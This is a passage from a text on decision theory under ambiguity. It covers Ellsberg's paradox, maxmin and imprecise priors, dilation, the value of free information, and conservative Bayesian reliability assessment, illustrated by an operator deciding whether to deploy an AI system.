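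It is therefore hard to claim that everyone who thinks carefully will accept the sure-thing principle. But a person can persist in a mistake, perhaps because she did not follow the argument against it, so we still need to examine the arguments themselves.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. So he should buy it without waiting for the result.

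Pawitan and Lee note that this story illustrates dominance, a simpler idea than Savage's axiom. Dominance tells a person to choose an option that is better in every case. Savage's axiom compares two pairs of options. If both options in a pair pay the same amount when some event happens, the axiom requires that changing this amount equally for both never changes which one a person prefers.

In Ellsberg's three-colour problem, the shared amount is the payoff on yellow. Raising it from nothing to $1 turns a bet on green into a bet against blue, and a bet on blue into a bet against green. The axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers betting on green to betting on blue to also prefer betting against blue to betting against green. Most ambiguity-averse people have the first preference but not the second. Savage defends the axiom informally by arguing that they would not do this if they considered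 each case separately. If the ball is yellow, their choice of bet makes no difference. If it isn't yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between winning on green and winning on blue.

Some people break the principle only because they do not go through the cases. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* describes choices in which people have one reason for an option if an event happens and a different reason for it if the event doesn't, but don't think of either reason while they are uncertain. An operator might want to extend a trial if an audit goes well, because the system is promising, and also if it goes badly, because she needs to know why. If she cannot decide until the audit is over, she has probably not thought through what she would do after each result.

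Ambiguity-averse people can go through the cases and still disagree with Savage, because each case changes what they know. The chance of green is exactly 1/3 at first, but if a player learns that the ball is not yellow, it could be anything from 1/3 to 1, depending on how many blue balls there are. So the player can say that her choice after learning this is a poor guide to her choice before.

### Outcomes that complement each other

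The usual defence of Ellsberg's choices is that the payoff on yellow is relevant because it affects how ambiguous the whole bet is. Camerer and Weber explain that the ambiguity of one event may disappear when a person combines it with another ambiguous event, as when a bet on blue also pays on yellow. On this view, blue and yellow are complements, much like a left and a right shoe.

Bayesians, who hold a single prior and maximise expected utility, reply that a left and a right shoe complement each other because people wear them together. The player draws only one ball, so she never receives both the prize on blue and the prize on yellow. If the ball is blue and she wins her dollar, it buys the same amount whether or not yellow would also have won. In 1952, Samuelson defended a similar axiom for known chances by arguing that only one outcome of a gamble can occur.

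A defender of ambiguity aversion might answer that knowing the odds is useful before the draw. An operator who knows that her system will fail about 500 times in a million tasks can hire enough people to handle the failures. But this advantage is part of her final payoff, so she can include it in her utilities and keep a single prior. She could even include the discomfort of not knowing the odds. But if we counted every such feeling, the theory would fit nearly any choice and could hardly ever be used to show that a choice was a mistake.

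For a single bet with no later choices to plan, the Bayesian reply seems stronger. The defender of ambiguity aversion still has to explain why a known chance is worth more than an unknown one when both lead to the same prizes and she has no reason to think the unknown chance is worse.

### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa went further and argued that anyone with a coin can turn the unknown urn into an even chance. Suppose that a share p of its balls are black and the rest are white. The player tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on white if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is

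½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. The unknown urn is then exactly as good as the 50:50 urn, and paying extra for the 50:50 urn would be a waste of money. The informational draws in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues could have done the same job as the coin, though few of their participants used them that way.

A coin flip can also be used to challenge the three-colour choices. Suppose one player bets on green if the coin lands heads and against green if it lands tails, while another does the same with blue.

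| Ball | Green plan wins if the coin lands | Blue plan wins if the coin lands |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Heads | Tails |
| Blue | Tails | Heads |
| Yellow | Tails | Tails |

Both plans offer a 50% chance of the same prize, whichever ball is drawn. Yet someone who makes Ellsberg's choices prefers the green plan's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Her best reply is that it matters whether she tosses the coin before or after the ball is drawn. If someone has already drawn the ball and put it in a box, a coin toss gives her an even chance of betting on its colour, whatever it is. If she tosses the coin first and it lands heads, she has an ordinary bet on black from the unknown urn, and the toss has given her no information about p.

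If she uses maxmin and p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the value of the bet can depend on when she tosses the coin. If she applies maxmin to the whole plan, as she would if she tossed the coin last, her worst-case chance of winning is 0.5. If she tosses the coin first and applies maxmin after it lands, the worst case is 0.3 for either colour, so she expects to value the bet at only 0.3.

A Bayesian thinks the order can't matter, because the coin and the ball don't affect each other and each combination is just as likely in either order. This is plausible, since few people would pay to find out which came first if both events took place in a locked room. A maxmin player can agree if she judges the whole plan in advance and sticks to it, but she may want to abandon the plan once the coin has landed.

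Raiffa's argument therefore doesn't refute maxmin, which recommends the coin plan to anyone who can commit to it. It does count against players who could pick a colour by tossing a coin but still pay extra for the known urn. Ellsberg noticed this possibility and stressed that his questions never let people choose both the colour and the urn.

An operator usually can't use the coin, because deploying an AI system is a bet on its success and nobody offers her the opposite bet on its failure. If she tosses a coin to decide between deploying and holding back, she only halves the stakes. After 1,000 clean tests, with s = 2, her range of −0.60 to +1 per task becomes −0.30 to +0.50, so holding back, which yields 0, still has the better worst case.

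To remove the ambiguity, the operator would need a contract that paid her 800 for every failure. Deployment would then earn exactly 1 unit per task, less the price of the contract. An insurer with a uniform prior would expect to pay out about 0.80 per task, so the two could agree on a price. But an insurer who used maxmin with the same set of priors as the operator would want at least 1.60 per task, which is more than the system earns.

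Randomising can help when one option does well exactly where another does badly. Suppose someone has to use one of two tools and knows that one fails once in 2,000 tasks and the other once in 500, but not which is which. If she chooses the tool for each task by a fair coin flip, her average failure rate is 0.00125 whichever tool is better.

### When someone chooses what to show

People also avoid unknown odds because someone else may have arranged them. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explain Ellsberg's choices as the result of rules of thumb suited to situations in which others can manipulate the odds. Someone who offers a bet usually expects to gain from it, so a sensible person wonders what the other side knows.

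A player with a single prior can make Ellsberg's choices if she suspects that the experimenter will rig the unknown urn against her. Suppose she has to announce her colour before he fills the urn. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he will fill it entirely with the other colour, and otherwise she thinks each colour is equally likely to be drawn. Her chance of winning is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 whether she bets on black or white, so she prefers the 50:50 urn for both bets.

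The earlier proof that no single prior fits these choices assumed the same share of black balls for both bets. Here the share depends on which colour she chooses, so the proof doesn't apply. If the experimenter had to fill the urn before she chose, she could protect herself with Raiffa's coin, because he couldn't stack the urn against a colour she hadn't picked yet.

An AI vendor can raise the odds that an operator sees a clean test result by choosing which results to show. Suppose an operator thinks the failure rate is either 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500 and gives the lower rate a prior weight of 40%. If she runs 1,000 tests herself and sees no failures, that weight rises to 75%, and deployment is worth +0.30 per task, given a loss of 800 per failure. Now suppose the vendor runs ten separate sets of 1,000 tests and shows her a clean set if there is one. A system that fails once in 500 tasks produces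 at least one clean set about 77% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 almost always does. Allowing for this selection, she gives the lower rate only a 47% weight after seeing a clean set. Deployment is then worth −0.04 per task, so she doesn't deploy.

If the vendor could run as many sets as he liked, a clean one would give her no information, and deployment would be worth −0.12. The more control the vendor has over the evidence, the closer her best policy comes to assuming the worst that the evidence allows. She can reach this policy through strategic reasoning, without being averse to ambiguity.

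This explanation probably doesn't account for all the choices in experiments, since many people avoided ambiguity even when a board of nails determined the urn's contents. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could reply that people bring their habits into the laboratory. Camerer and Weber mention a similar explanation, that people carry over the useful rule of not betting when others may know more. But applying a habit where nobody can cheat them is still a mistake, even if the habit is useful elsewhere.

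The strategic reason for caution doesn't apply to the operator if she draws the test tasks herself from the mix that the system will handle in use. It may apply after deployment if hostile users can search for inputs that make the system fail, because the failure rate then depends partly on their choices.

*Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling* (Schneeweiss, 1999) gives another explanation consistent with Savage's axioms. People may judge a bet as if they were going to repeat it. Suppose a player draws 100 times from the same urn, replacing the ball each time, and wins $1 whenever it is black. From the 50:50 urn she will win about $50, give or take $5. From the unknown urn, under a uniform prior, every total from $0 to $100 is equally likely. If she dislikes risk, she should prefer the 50:50 urn, and the same is true for bets on white.

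This reasoning is a mistake for a single draw, but it is sound for an AI system deployed on a million tasks that all share one unknown failure rate. So a critic would have to rule out selective evidence and ordinary risk aversion before attributing an operator's caution to ambiguity aversion.

### When no prior can be justified

In 2009, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite argued that satisfying Savage's axioms is not always rational. Gilboa and Schmeidler had earlier proved the main theorem behind maxmin.

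One argument that ambiguity aversion can be rational starts from the idea that people want rational decisions to be both coherent and justified. A person's decisions are coherent if they fit together, and justified if she can give good reasons for the beliefs behind them. Savage's axioms test only for coherence, so an operator who was certain, for no reason, that her system never failed on Tuesdays could satisfy all of them.

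A decision maker with enough evidence to justify a prior can be coherent and have good reasons for her beliefs. Without that evidence, she can stay coherent only by picking a prior and acting as though she had reasons for it. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler thought it could then be more rational to admit that she has no prior, even if that makes her somewhat less coherent. They compared this to a moral dilemma, in which a person has to compromise between two duties.

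They also questioned how much the axioms require of people. To derive a prior, Savage requires a person to rank every conceivable act, including ones nobody will ever offer her. An operator would need a preference between winning a prize if the failure rate lies between 0.0010 and 0.0011 and winning the same prize if it lies between 0.0020 and 0.0022. She may have no such preference, and then any answer she gave would be arbitrary, as would the prior that Savage's theorem derived from it. The axioms are more convincing for a short list of natural possibilities, such as the horses in a race.

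Economists have since developed many alternatives for such cases. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys decision theories for beliefs that no single prior can express. Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize this work, but their *Rejoinder* (2009) grants that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

One Bayesian reply is that a prior describes a person's own uncertainty, so it doesn't need support from evidence the way a scientific claim does. On this view, the person should ask which distribution best fits what she knows and doesn't know, and anyone who says that none fits needs to argue for that. Defenders of sets answer that the burden of proof is on defenders of a single prior, because they claim that exactly one distribution fits. Neither side seems able to shift the burden to the other.

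A better reply is that the alternatives also require unjustified choices, such as the strength s in the imprecise beta model. If lack of justification is a reason to reject an operator's prior, it is also a reason to reject her set. She does assume less with a set than with a prior, as Gilboa and his co-authors could point out, but her decision may depend just as much on what she assumes.

Their argument implies that an operator may have no prior, but not that she should give extra weight to the worst case. She could equally use minimax regret, or treat both options as permissible and pick either. A case for ambiguity aversion needs a further premise, perhaps that a decision-maker who can't justify her estimate should protect other people from the consequences if it is wrong. That premise is about responsibility rather than logic, and it is more convincing when failures harm people who had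 no say in the deployment.

Finally, Bayesians argue that giving up coherence has serious drawbacks. Al-Najjar and Weinstein warn in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information.

### What each side has to accept

After 1,000 clean tests, an operator with a uniform prior values her system about the same as one that has failed 1,000 times in just over a million tasks. If she needs only one task done, she should choose the barely tested system when it offers a bonus of 0.01 units. She must also defend her choice of prior, even though a colleague with a different default prior might decide the opposite and the test results could not show either of them wrong.

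An operator who uses maxmin with s = 2 holds back at a failure cost of 800. This decision alone doesn't commit her to anything strange, because a person with one pessimistic prior would make it too. The problem arises when she makes a second decision.

Suppose the system runs in the background even if she doesn't use its output, so she can always see whether it would have failed. Someone gives her a free contract that pays 800 whenever the system fails on a task, whether or not she has deployed it.

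| Option | Payoff if the task succeeds | Payoff if the task fails | Expected value over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 | −799 | −0.60 to +1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy, with the contract | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Hold back, with the contract | 0 | 800 | 0 to +1.60 |

She deploys only if she has the contract, yet the contract adds 800 to both options if the task fails and nothing to either if it succeeds. Pawitan and Lee describe a principle, closely related to the sure-thing principle, that such an addition should never change a person's choice. An expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice with or without the contract.

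The maxmin operator can explain her switch by saying that the contract covers her losses if she deploys, whereas if she holds back it is another bet on an unknown failure rate. But under every prior in her set, the contract raises the value of both options by the same amount. To defend the switch, she has to accept that the better choice can depend on more than how the options compare under each of those priors.

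## Choices in sequence and the value of further tests

An operator usually makes several decisions about an AI system. She might run some tests, start a small trial, buy insurance against failures and then test again. She can make these decisions one at a time and keep them consistent if she uses a single prior, but with a set of priors she may turn down two offers that together guarantee a gain, or prefer not to see free test results.

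### Two contracts on one system

Elga used a pair of bets on the same event to argue that perfectly rational people assign a single probability to every event. For the operator, the event could be that the system fails at least once in its next 1,000 tasks.

| Contract | No failure | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | +15 | −10 |
| B | −10 | +15 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

She decides about contract A and immediately afterwards about contract B. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, and she learns nothing about the system in between. Signing both earns her 5 for certain, and refusing both earns nothing. Elga's premise is that a perfectly rational person signs at least one. He doesn't claim that everyone should sign both, since someone who is nearly sure of a failure expects to earn more by signing only B.

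Anyone with a single probability q of a failure will accept at least one of the two contracts. Contract A has an expected value of 15 − 25q, which is positive if q is below 60%. Contract B has an expected value of 25q − 10, which is positive if q is above 40%. Every value of q therefore makes at least one of them attractive. But after 1,000 clean tests, the imprecise beta model with s = 2 allows any q from 0 to 75%. Contract A is then worth between −3.75 and +15, and contract B between −10 and +8.75. E-admissibility and maximality permit someone with this range of probabilities to refuse each contract in turn, so she may end up without the 5 she would have gained by accepting both.

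Elga originally made the same objection to maxmin, since both contracts have a negative worst case, but withdrew it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maxmin operator who has signed A will also sign B, because B turns a worst case of −3.75 into a certain +5. If she has refused A, she will refuse B too and earn nothing. When she looks ahead, she therefore signs A. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also defend maxmin against Elga's objection. The defence depends on her knowing that B is coming. If the second offer surprises her, she will already have refused A, and she will then refuse B.

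### Ways to avoid refusing both

An operator who prefers a permissive rule needs another way to secure the 5. She could let her choices narrow her set of priors. When she refuses A, she drops every prior under which signing it was the better choice. Her range for q shrinks to between 60% and 75%, which makes contract B worth at least +5, so she signs it. But she now considers a failure more likely than not, when all she has learned is that she declined a contract. Elga compares this to a person who becomes confident that it will rain because he has put on a poncho.

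She could instead keep her beliefs, plan to sign B if she refuses A, and stick to that plan. Elga objects by imagining that she was never offered A. Her beliefs about the system and the money at stake in B would be the same, yet she would be free to refuse B. If she cares only about money, it is hard to see why refusing A should require her to sign B. He makes the same objection to a rule that lets her refuse either A or B but not both.

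Resolute choice theorists answer that people who keep their plans do better by their own standards. This seems a good answer here, because the plan never requires the operator to do anything she considers worse. Given her beliefs, it is permissible for her to sign B or to refuse it, and the plan only settles which she does.

A stricter rule would also work. If she values each contract at the midpoint of its range, A is worth about +5.6 and she signs it. But Elga points out that this undermines the usual reason for having a range. If her evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it would be strange for it to determine an exact price for every contract. He later added the philosopher Sarah Moss's observation that someone who follows the midpoint rule can bet in ways that match no single prior, so the rule doesn't provide the consistency that a single prior would.

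The remaining reply, which Levi gave, is to accept that refusing both contracts is permissible. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument would prove too much, since it could equally show that any two goods can be compared.

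An organisation can miss a certain profit by judging two proposals separately. Suppose an insurer offers to pay 800 for every failure, for a premium of 0.90 per task. After 1,000 clean tests, with s = 2, the contract alone is worth between −0.90 and +0.70 per task, and deployment alone is worth between −0.60 and +1. Together they earn a guaranteed 0.10 per task. If one team decides about insurance and another about deployment, and each applies maxmin to its own proposal, the organisation will refuse both.

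### Evidence that widens a range

New information can also cause trouble. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the operator's sight, and an unrelated event has an unknown probability x. A friend who sees both tells her only whether they agree, meaning that the coin landed heads and the event happened, or the coin landed tails and it didn't. Heads and the event occur together with probability x/2, and tails without the event has probability (1 − x)/2, so the two agree with probability 1/2. If she hears that they agree, her probability for heads becomes

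(x/2) / (1/2) = x

If she hears that they disagree, her probability for heads becomes 1 − x. If x could be anything from 0 to 1, that probability widens from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, whatever her friend tells her. Statisticians call this dilation.

An automated grader can have the same effect. Suppose the operator has one output from a type of task on which the system fails 20% of the time, according to a long record of human checks. The grader labels the output "pass" or "fail". For some types of task, someone has entered the answer key backwards, so every label is wrong. The operator doesn't know whether this is one of those types, and puts the chance that its labels are correct at anything from 30% to 90%. If the label is "pass", her probability that the output is wrong changes from 20% to a range of 3% to 37%. If the label is "fail", it changes to a range of 10%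 to 69%. Both ranges include the 20% she started with.

In 1993, Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman linked dilation in general to independence. For dilation to occur, each possible result has to raise the probability under some priors and lower it under others. If the set contains the averages of its members, it must then include a prior under which the result makes no difference. In the grader's case, this is the prior that gives the labels a 50% chance of being the right way round. If the operator could rule out any chance below 60%, a "pass" would lower her probability of an error to between 3% and 14%, and a "fail" would raise it to between 27% and 69%. Checking a single output of this type by hand would tell her even more, because it would show whether the labels were reversed.

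In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue against sets of priors. He relied on the reflection principle, by which a person's present opinion should match the opinion she expects to have later. In the coin example, the operator knows that her probability for heads will soon range from 0 to 1, whatever she hears. The principle implies that it should already have that range, which is absurd for a coin she knows to be fair. White also thought that learning whether the coin agrees with an event she knows nothing about should not change her probability for heads.

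Joyce answered that the news is irrelevant only if x is exactly one half. A committee member who gives the event a 90% chance has good reason to treat agreement as evidence for heads. That member moves to 90% if told that the two agree and to 10% if told that they disagree. Each report is equally likely, so the expected opinion is 50%, as the reflection principle requires. Every other member satisfies the principle in the same way. The committee's range is the same after either report, but a member who moves up after one report moves down after the other, so the two sets of opinions behind the range are different.

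This is convincing as an account of belief. Someone who cannot tell whether a witness is honest or always lies does not know what to conclude from his testimony. But Joyce's answer doesn't help an operator who was ready to act on the original 20% and no longer has a single figure.

### Refusing free test results

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility for someone with a single prior. Write r for a possible test result, a for an option, and U(a | r) for the option's expected utility after that result. Then

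Σ P(r) × max U(a | r) ≥ max Σ P(r) × U(a | r)

where each maximum is over the options. On the left, the person sees the result and then picks the best option. On the right, she has to pick one option for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because she is always free to pick the same option whatever she sees. The theorem assumes that the evidence costs nothing, that gathering it doesn't change the payoffs, and that she will update her prior in the usual way.

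Suppose using the output from the graded task earns 1 if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, and discarding it earns nothing. With a 20% chance of an error, using it has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.20. The table shows the operator's expected payoff if she ignores the label and if she reads it before deciding.

| Chance that the labels are the right way round | Ignore the label | Read the label |
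|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.20 | +0.38 |
| 50% | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 75% | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| 90% | +0.20 | +0.66 |
| Anything from 30% to 90%, with maxmin | +0.20 | 0 |

At 30% she uses the output only if the grader fails it, because the labels are probably reversed. At 50% the label is useless but harmless. With maxmin, she discards the output whatever the label, because the worst case for using it is −0.47 after a "pass" and −1.77 after a "fail". If she foresees this, she will prefer not to read the label and will accept a loss of up to 0.20 to avoid it. Yet if she acted on any single prior in her set, she would have no reason to avoid the label.

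In an erratum, Elga credits Seidenfeld with showing in 2004 that maxmin can require a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld returned in 2008 to the question of when someone would pay to stay ignorant.

Permissive rules do not force the operator to avoid the label, but they allow her to do worse after reading it. Before she reads it, using the output is the only permissible option, because it is worth +0.20 under every prior. Afterwards she may either use the output or discard it, so she may discard it every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele suggested in 2016 that part of Good's result can survive for sets of priors. They favoured rules that permit a person to avoid free evidence over rules that can require her to avoid it. This is an improvement on maxmin, though an operator might reasonably want a rule that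 requires her to read the label.

A maxmin operator can still have good reason to run ordinary tests, so using a set of priors does not always make her averse to information. In this example, she is averse because she doesn't know how the label relates to the quality of the output. She could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to use the output whatever the label is. That plan is worth +0.20 under every prior and is the best available under the maxmin rule. But once she has seen the label, following the same rule means abandoning the plan.

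### Changed plans

Al-Najjar and Weinstein work through the consequences of such reversals in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier draft of their 2009 critique. They use a version of Ellsberg's three-colour problem in which people know only that a third of the balls are green. Before the draw, a player may pay 3 for a ticket that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on green or blue for a prize of 10.

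| Plan | Wins on | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, then bet on green | Green | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on blue | Blue | 0 |
| Pay 3, then bet on green | Green or yellow | 0.33 |
| Pay 3, then bet on blue | Blue or yellow | 3.67 |

A maxmin player chooses the last plan. If the ticket cost 4, she would not buy it and would plan to bet on green. So when she learns that the ball is not yellow, her choice between green and blue depends on whether she bought a ticket that is now worthless. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of letting money already spent influence a new decision.

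That is what happens if she keeps to her plan. If she reconsiders after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of green runs from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of blue from 0 to 2/3. Under maxmin she now prefers green, so she switches and ends up with a combination she had valued at only 0.33. In a variant of the problem, she pays a small fee to keep her options open, then switches to a bet she could have had without the fee, so she is worse off whatever colour the ball is.

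A player who anticipates the switch would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the defence that this is sensible self-control. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes has an urge he cannot reason away, but the player's set of priors is only her own way of thinking about the urn, and she can change it if it leads her to avoid information.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that she drop any priors that would make her abandon her plan. If she has bought the ticket, she drops every prior that gave blue less than a 1/6 chance. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, she then gives blue at least a 1/3 chance and has no reason to switch. If she hasn't bought it, she keeps those priors, and the chance of blue may be as low as zero. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs about the same urn, on the same evidence, would depend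 on what she had bought.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism is strong against anyone who treats maxmin or the smooth ambiguity rule as a complete theory of rational choice. A defender has to choose between reversing plans, avoiding information and letting past options affect present choices. The last seems the least damaging, because the player had a reason for betting on blue when she made the plan, and keeping to it doesn't leave her worse off, whatever colour the ball is. The criticism does not cover every way of choosing with a set, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave aside minimax regret and theories in which people cannot compare some of their options.

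### Sets that prevent reversals

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition on a set of priors, called rectangularity, that rules out reversals under maxmin. It applies to a particular schedule of information, such as reading one label before deciding whether to use an output. The set has to contain every prior built by taking the chances of the possible results from one member and the updated opinion after each result from any others. The worst case for a whole plan is then made up of the worst cases at each step, so a plan that looks best in advance still looks best after the result.

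The operator's set for the grader does not meet the condition. Its members disagree about the labels, but they all agree that the system fails 20% of the time. To satisfy the condition, she would have to combine the lowest chance of a "pass", 38%, with the highest chance of an error after each label:

0.38 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.69 = 0.57

At the other extreme, the overall chance of an error would be about 5%, so before reading any label she would have to allow for a failure rate between 5% and 57%. She would discard the output with or without the label, so she would never reverse a plan or avoid information. But she would have to give up the 20%, the one figure her evidence supported well.

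The three-colour urn has the same problem. If the player expects to learn whether the ball is yellow, a rectangular set must include a prior that gives green a chance of only 1/9, although she knows that a third of the balls are green. If she expects to learn only whether the ball is green, her original set is already rectangular. Her opinion about the urn would therefore depend on what she expected someone to tell her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a theory of rational choice should provide a way to use any information, including the kinds that cause it difficulty.

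Halpern and Leung offer a more limited guarantee for their weighted regret rule. It applies only when every available plan does the same thing after a "fail". In that case, if the operator would prefer using the output to discarding it after a "pass", then before reading the label she will also prefer the plan of using it after a "pass", which allows her to keep the 20%.

### Which test to run next

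An operator with a limited budget has to decide which part of a system to test. *A Comparison of Information Management using Imprecise Probabilities and Precise Bayesian Updating* (Aughenbaugh and Herrmann, 2008) compares single priors and sets of priors for a system with three components. The system fails if component A fails, or if B and C both fail. An AI product would have this structure if one model drafted every answer, any error in the draft made the product fail, and two other models backed each other up at a later step.

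The engineers could run 12 tests of individual components. With single priors, they expected A and B each to fail 15% of the time and C 55% of the time, and gave their opinion about B much less weight. With sets, the expected failure rate ranged from 15% to 20% for A, from 15% to 55% for B and from 55% to 60% for C, and the weight of each opinion also varied. For each plan, Aughenbaugh and Herrmann worked out every possible combination of results. The table shows the worst of them in percentage points, using the standard deviation of the posterior for the system's failure rate with single priors, and the width of the range of expected failure rates with sets.

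| Tests of A, B and C | Single priors, largest standard deviation | Sets, widest range |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 14.2 | 24.4 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12.3 | 25.2 |
| 0, 12, 0 | 13.2 | 14.9 |
| 0, 0, 12 | 17.1 | 31.1 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 14.0 | 18.2 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 6, 0, 6 | 15.1 | 30.2 |
| 0, 6, 6 | 13.3 | 21.7 |

An engineer with single priors who wanted the smallest worst-case spread would test only A, which has no backup. An engineer with sets of priors who wanted the smallest worst-case range would test only B, because her opinion about B is the least settled. Testing only A could even leave her with a slightly wider range than she had before testing.

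Aughenbaugh and Herrmann also tried a shortcut based only on each component's contribution to the present uncertainty, without working through the possible test results. With a set of priors, C appeared hardly worth testing by this measure. Yet four tests of each component gave a smaller worst-case variance than any other plan. The shortcut takes much less computation, but it treats components one at a time and misses the combined effect of the tests.

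The comparison shows that the two methods can recommend different tests, but not which recommendation is better. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann left the economic value of the tests to later work. Paying to narrow the range is worthwhile only if the narrower range might change a decision.

In the earlier example, an operator with a uniform prior had seen 1,000 clean tests and planned to run 100,000 tasks, with each failure costing 800 units. Another 1,000 tests were worth about 15,000 units to her. The table adds a smaller batch and the values under maxmin, assuming she can order one batch before her final decision.

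| Extra tests | Value with a uniform prior | Value with maxmin and s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 11,000 units | 0 |
| 1,000 | About 15,000 units | About 5,000 units |

With a uniform prior, she would deploy now, and a single failure in the next 500 tests would change her mind. With maxmin, she would hold back now and would still hold back after 500 more clean tests, when the worst case for deployment would be −0.07 per task, so the smaller batch is worth nothing to her. After 1,000 more clean tests, the worst case would be +0.20, and under even the most pessimistic prior she has a 25% chance of seeing them, which accounts for the 5,000 units. If she can order only one batch, she should order at least 599 tests or none.

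## Conservative Bayesian inference for software and autonomous vehicles

An operator who uses the imprecise beta model has to choose a strength s that her evidence does not support. Reliability engineers, many of them at City St George's, University of London, instead ask an assessor for a few statements about the failure rate that she can defend. They take the set of all priors consistent with those statements and report the worst result, a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. They first applied it to equipment such as nuclear protection systems, and later to autonomous vehicles.

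### From a few beliefs to a worst case

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out the method as a series of steps. The operator could follow them like this:

1. She chooses a claim, for example that her system's failure rate is at most the break-even rate of 1 in 800.
2. She chooses a model of the tests, here the usual probability of (1 − p)^n for n clean ones.
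3. She states only the beliefs she can justify. Suppose her engineers aimed for a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and she is 90% confident that they achieved it.
4. She keeps every prior that gives a 90% probability to rates up to 1 in 10,000, however it distributes that 90% and the other 10%.
5. She updates them all and reports the lowest probability that any of them gives to the claim.

After 1,000 clean tests, that lowest probability is 97%. If she had been only 10% confident that her engineers had met the target, it would be 26%.

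The result therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, were free of safety faults, then lowering it to allow for doubts about the data. For an autonomous vehicle, much of the confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car in an emergency. Such a subsystem may not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

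### Why the worst prior uses so few failure rates

The operator's set contains infinitely many priors, but she can find the worst one by reasoning about where it puts its probability. Her confidence in the claim after the tests is

G/(G + B)

where G is the probability of a good system producing the clean record, and B is the probability of a bad system producing it. Here a good system is one whose failure rate is at most 1 in 800. The worst prior makes G as small as possible and B as large as possible.

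The 90% must go on rates up to 1 in 10,000. G is smallest if it all goes on exactly 1 in 10,000, because a better system would be more likely to pass the tests. The other 10% does the most damage just above 1 in 800. Below that rate it would support the claim, and far above it the system would probably have failed a test. Her lowest confidence is then

0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.286) = 0.97

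Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior does not describe the assessor's beliefs. Her beliefs are the statements that define the set of priors, and the worst prior is the most pessimistic way of filling in what they leave open. It may allow only two values for the failure rate, though nobody thinks that only two are possible.

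### Accepting or rejecting a system

Salako and Muhammad point out that deciding this way is a case of maxmin. In their version, the value of accepting the software is the probability that it will complete some number of future tasks without failing. The value of rejecting it is fixed at the lowest such probability the assessor would tolerate. She accepts the software if its worst value over the updated set is at least that high. Because she looks for the worst case only after updating, she can face the same changes of plan as any other maxmin operator.

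Many assessors instead accept a system once they are 95% confident that its failure rate is below a limit. This treats a wrong acceptance as 19 times as bad as a right acceptance is good, however far the system is over the limit. The operator knows her costs, so she could skip the confidence level and calculate the worst expected utility directly. With 90% confidence in the target, the highest expected failure rate across her set of priors after 1,000 clean tests is 0.00014, and deployment is worth at least +0.89 per task at a failure cost of 800. With 10% confidence it is worth at least +0.04, so she still deploys. Under the imprecise beta model with s = 2, the worst value was −0.60. A justified belief about the target can therefore replace the choice of s, but she has to be able to defend that belief to someone who disagrees.

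### How many miles a vehicle must drive

Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a vehicle needs about 275 million miles without a fatality to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

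Zhao and colleagues compared this figure with the conservative method. They assumed a target fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or about one fatality in 9 billion miles.

| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical, as in the RAND study | 275 million |
| Uniform prior | 275 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the target | 69 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the target | 476 million |

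The conservative figures follow from the two-point prior. If θ is the prior confidence, h the human fatality rate and ε the target rate, the number of miles is approximately

ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (h − ε)

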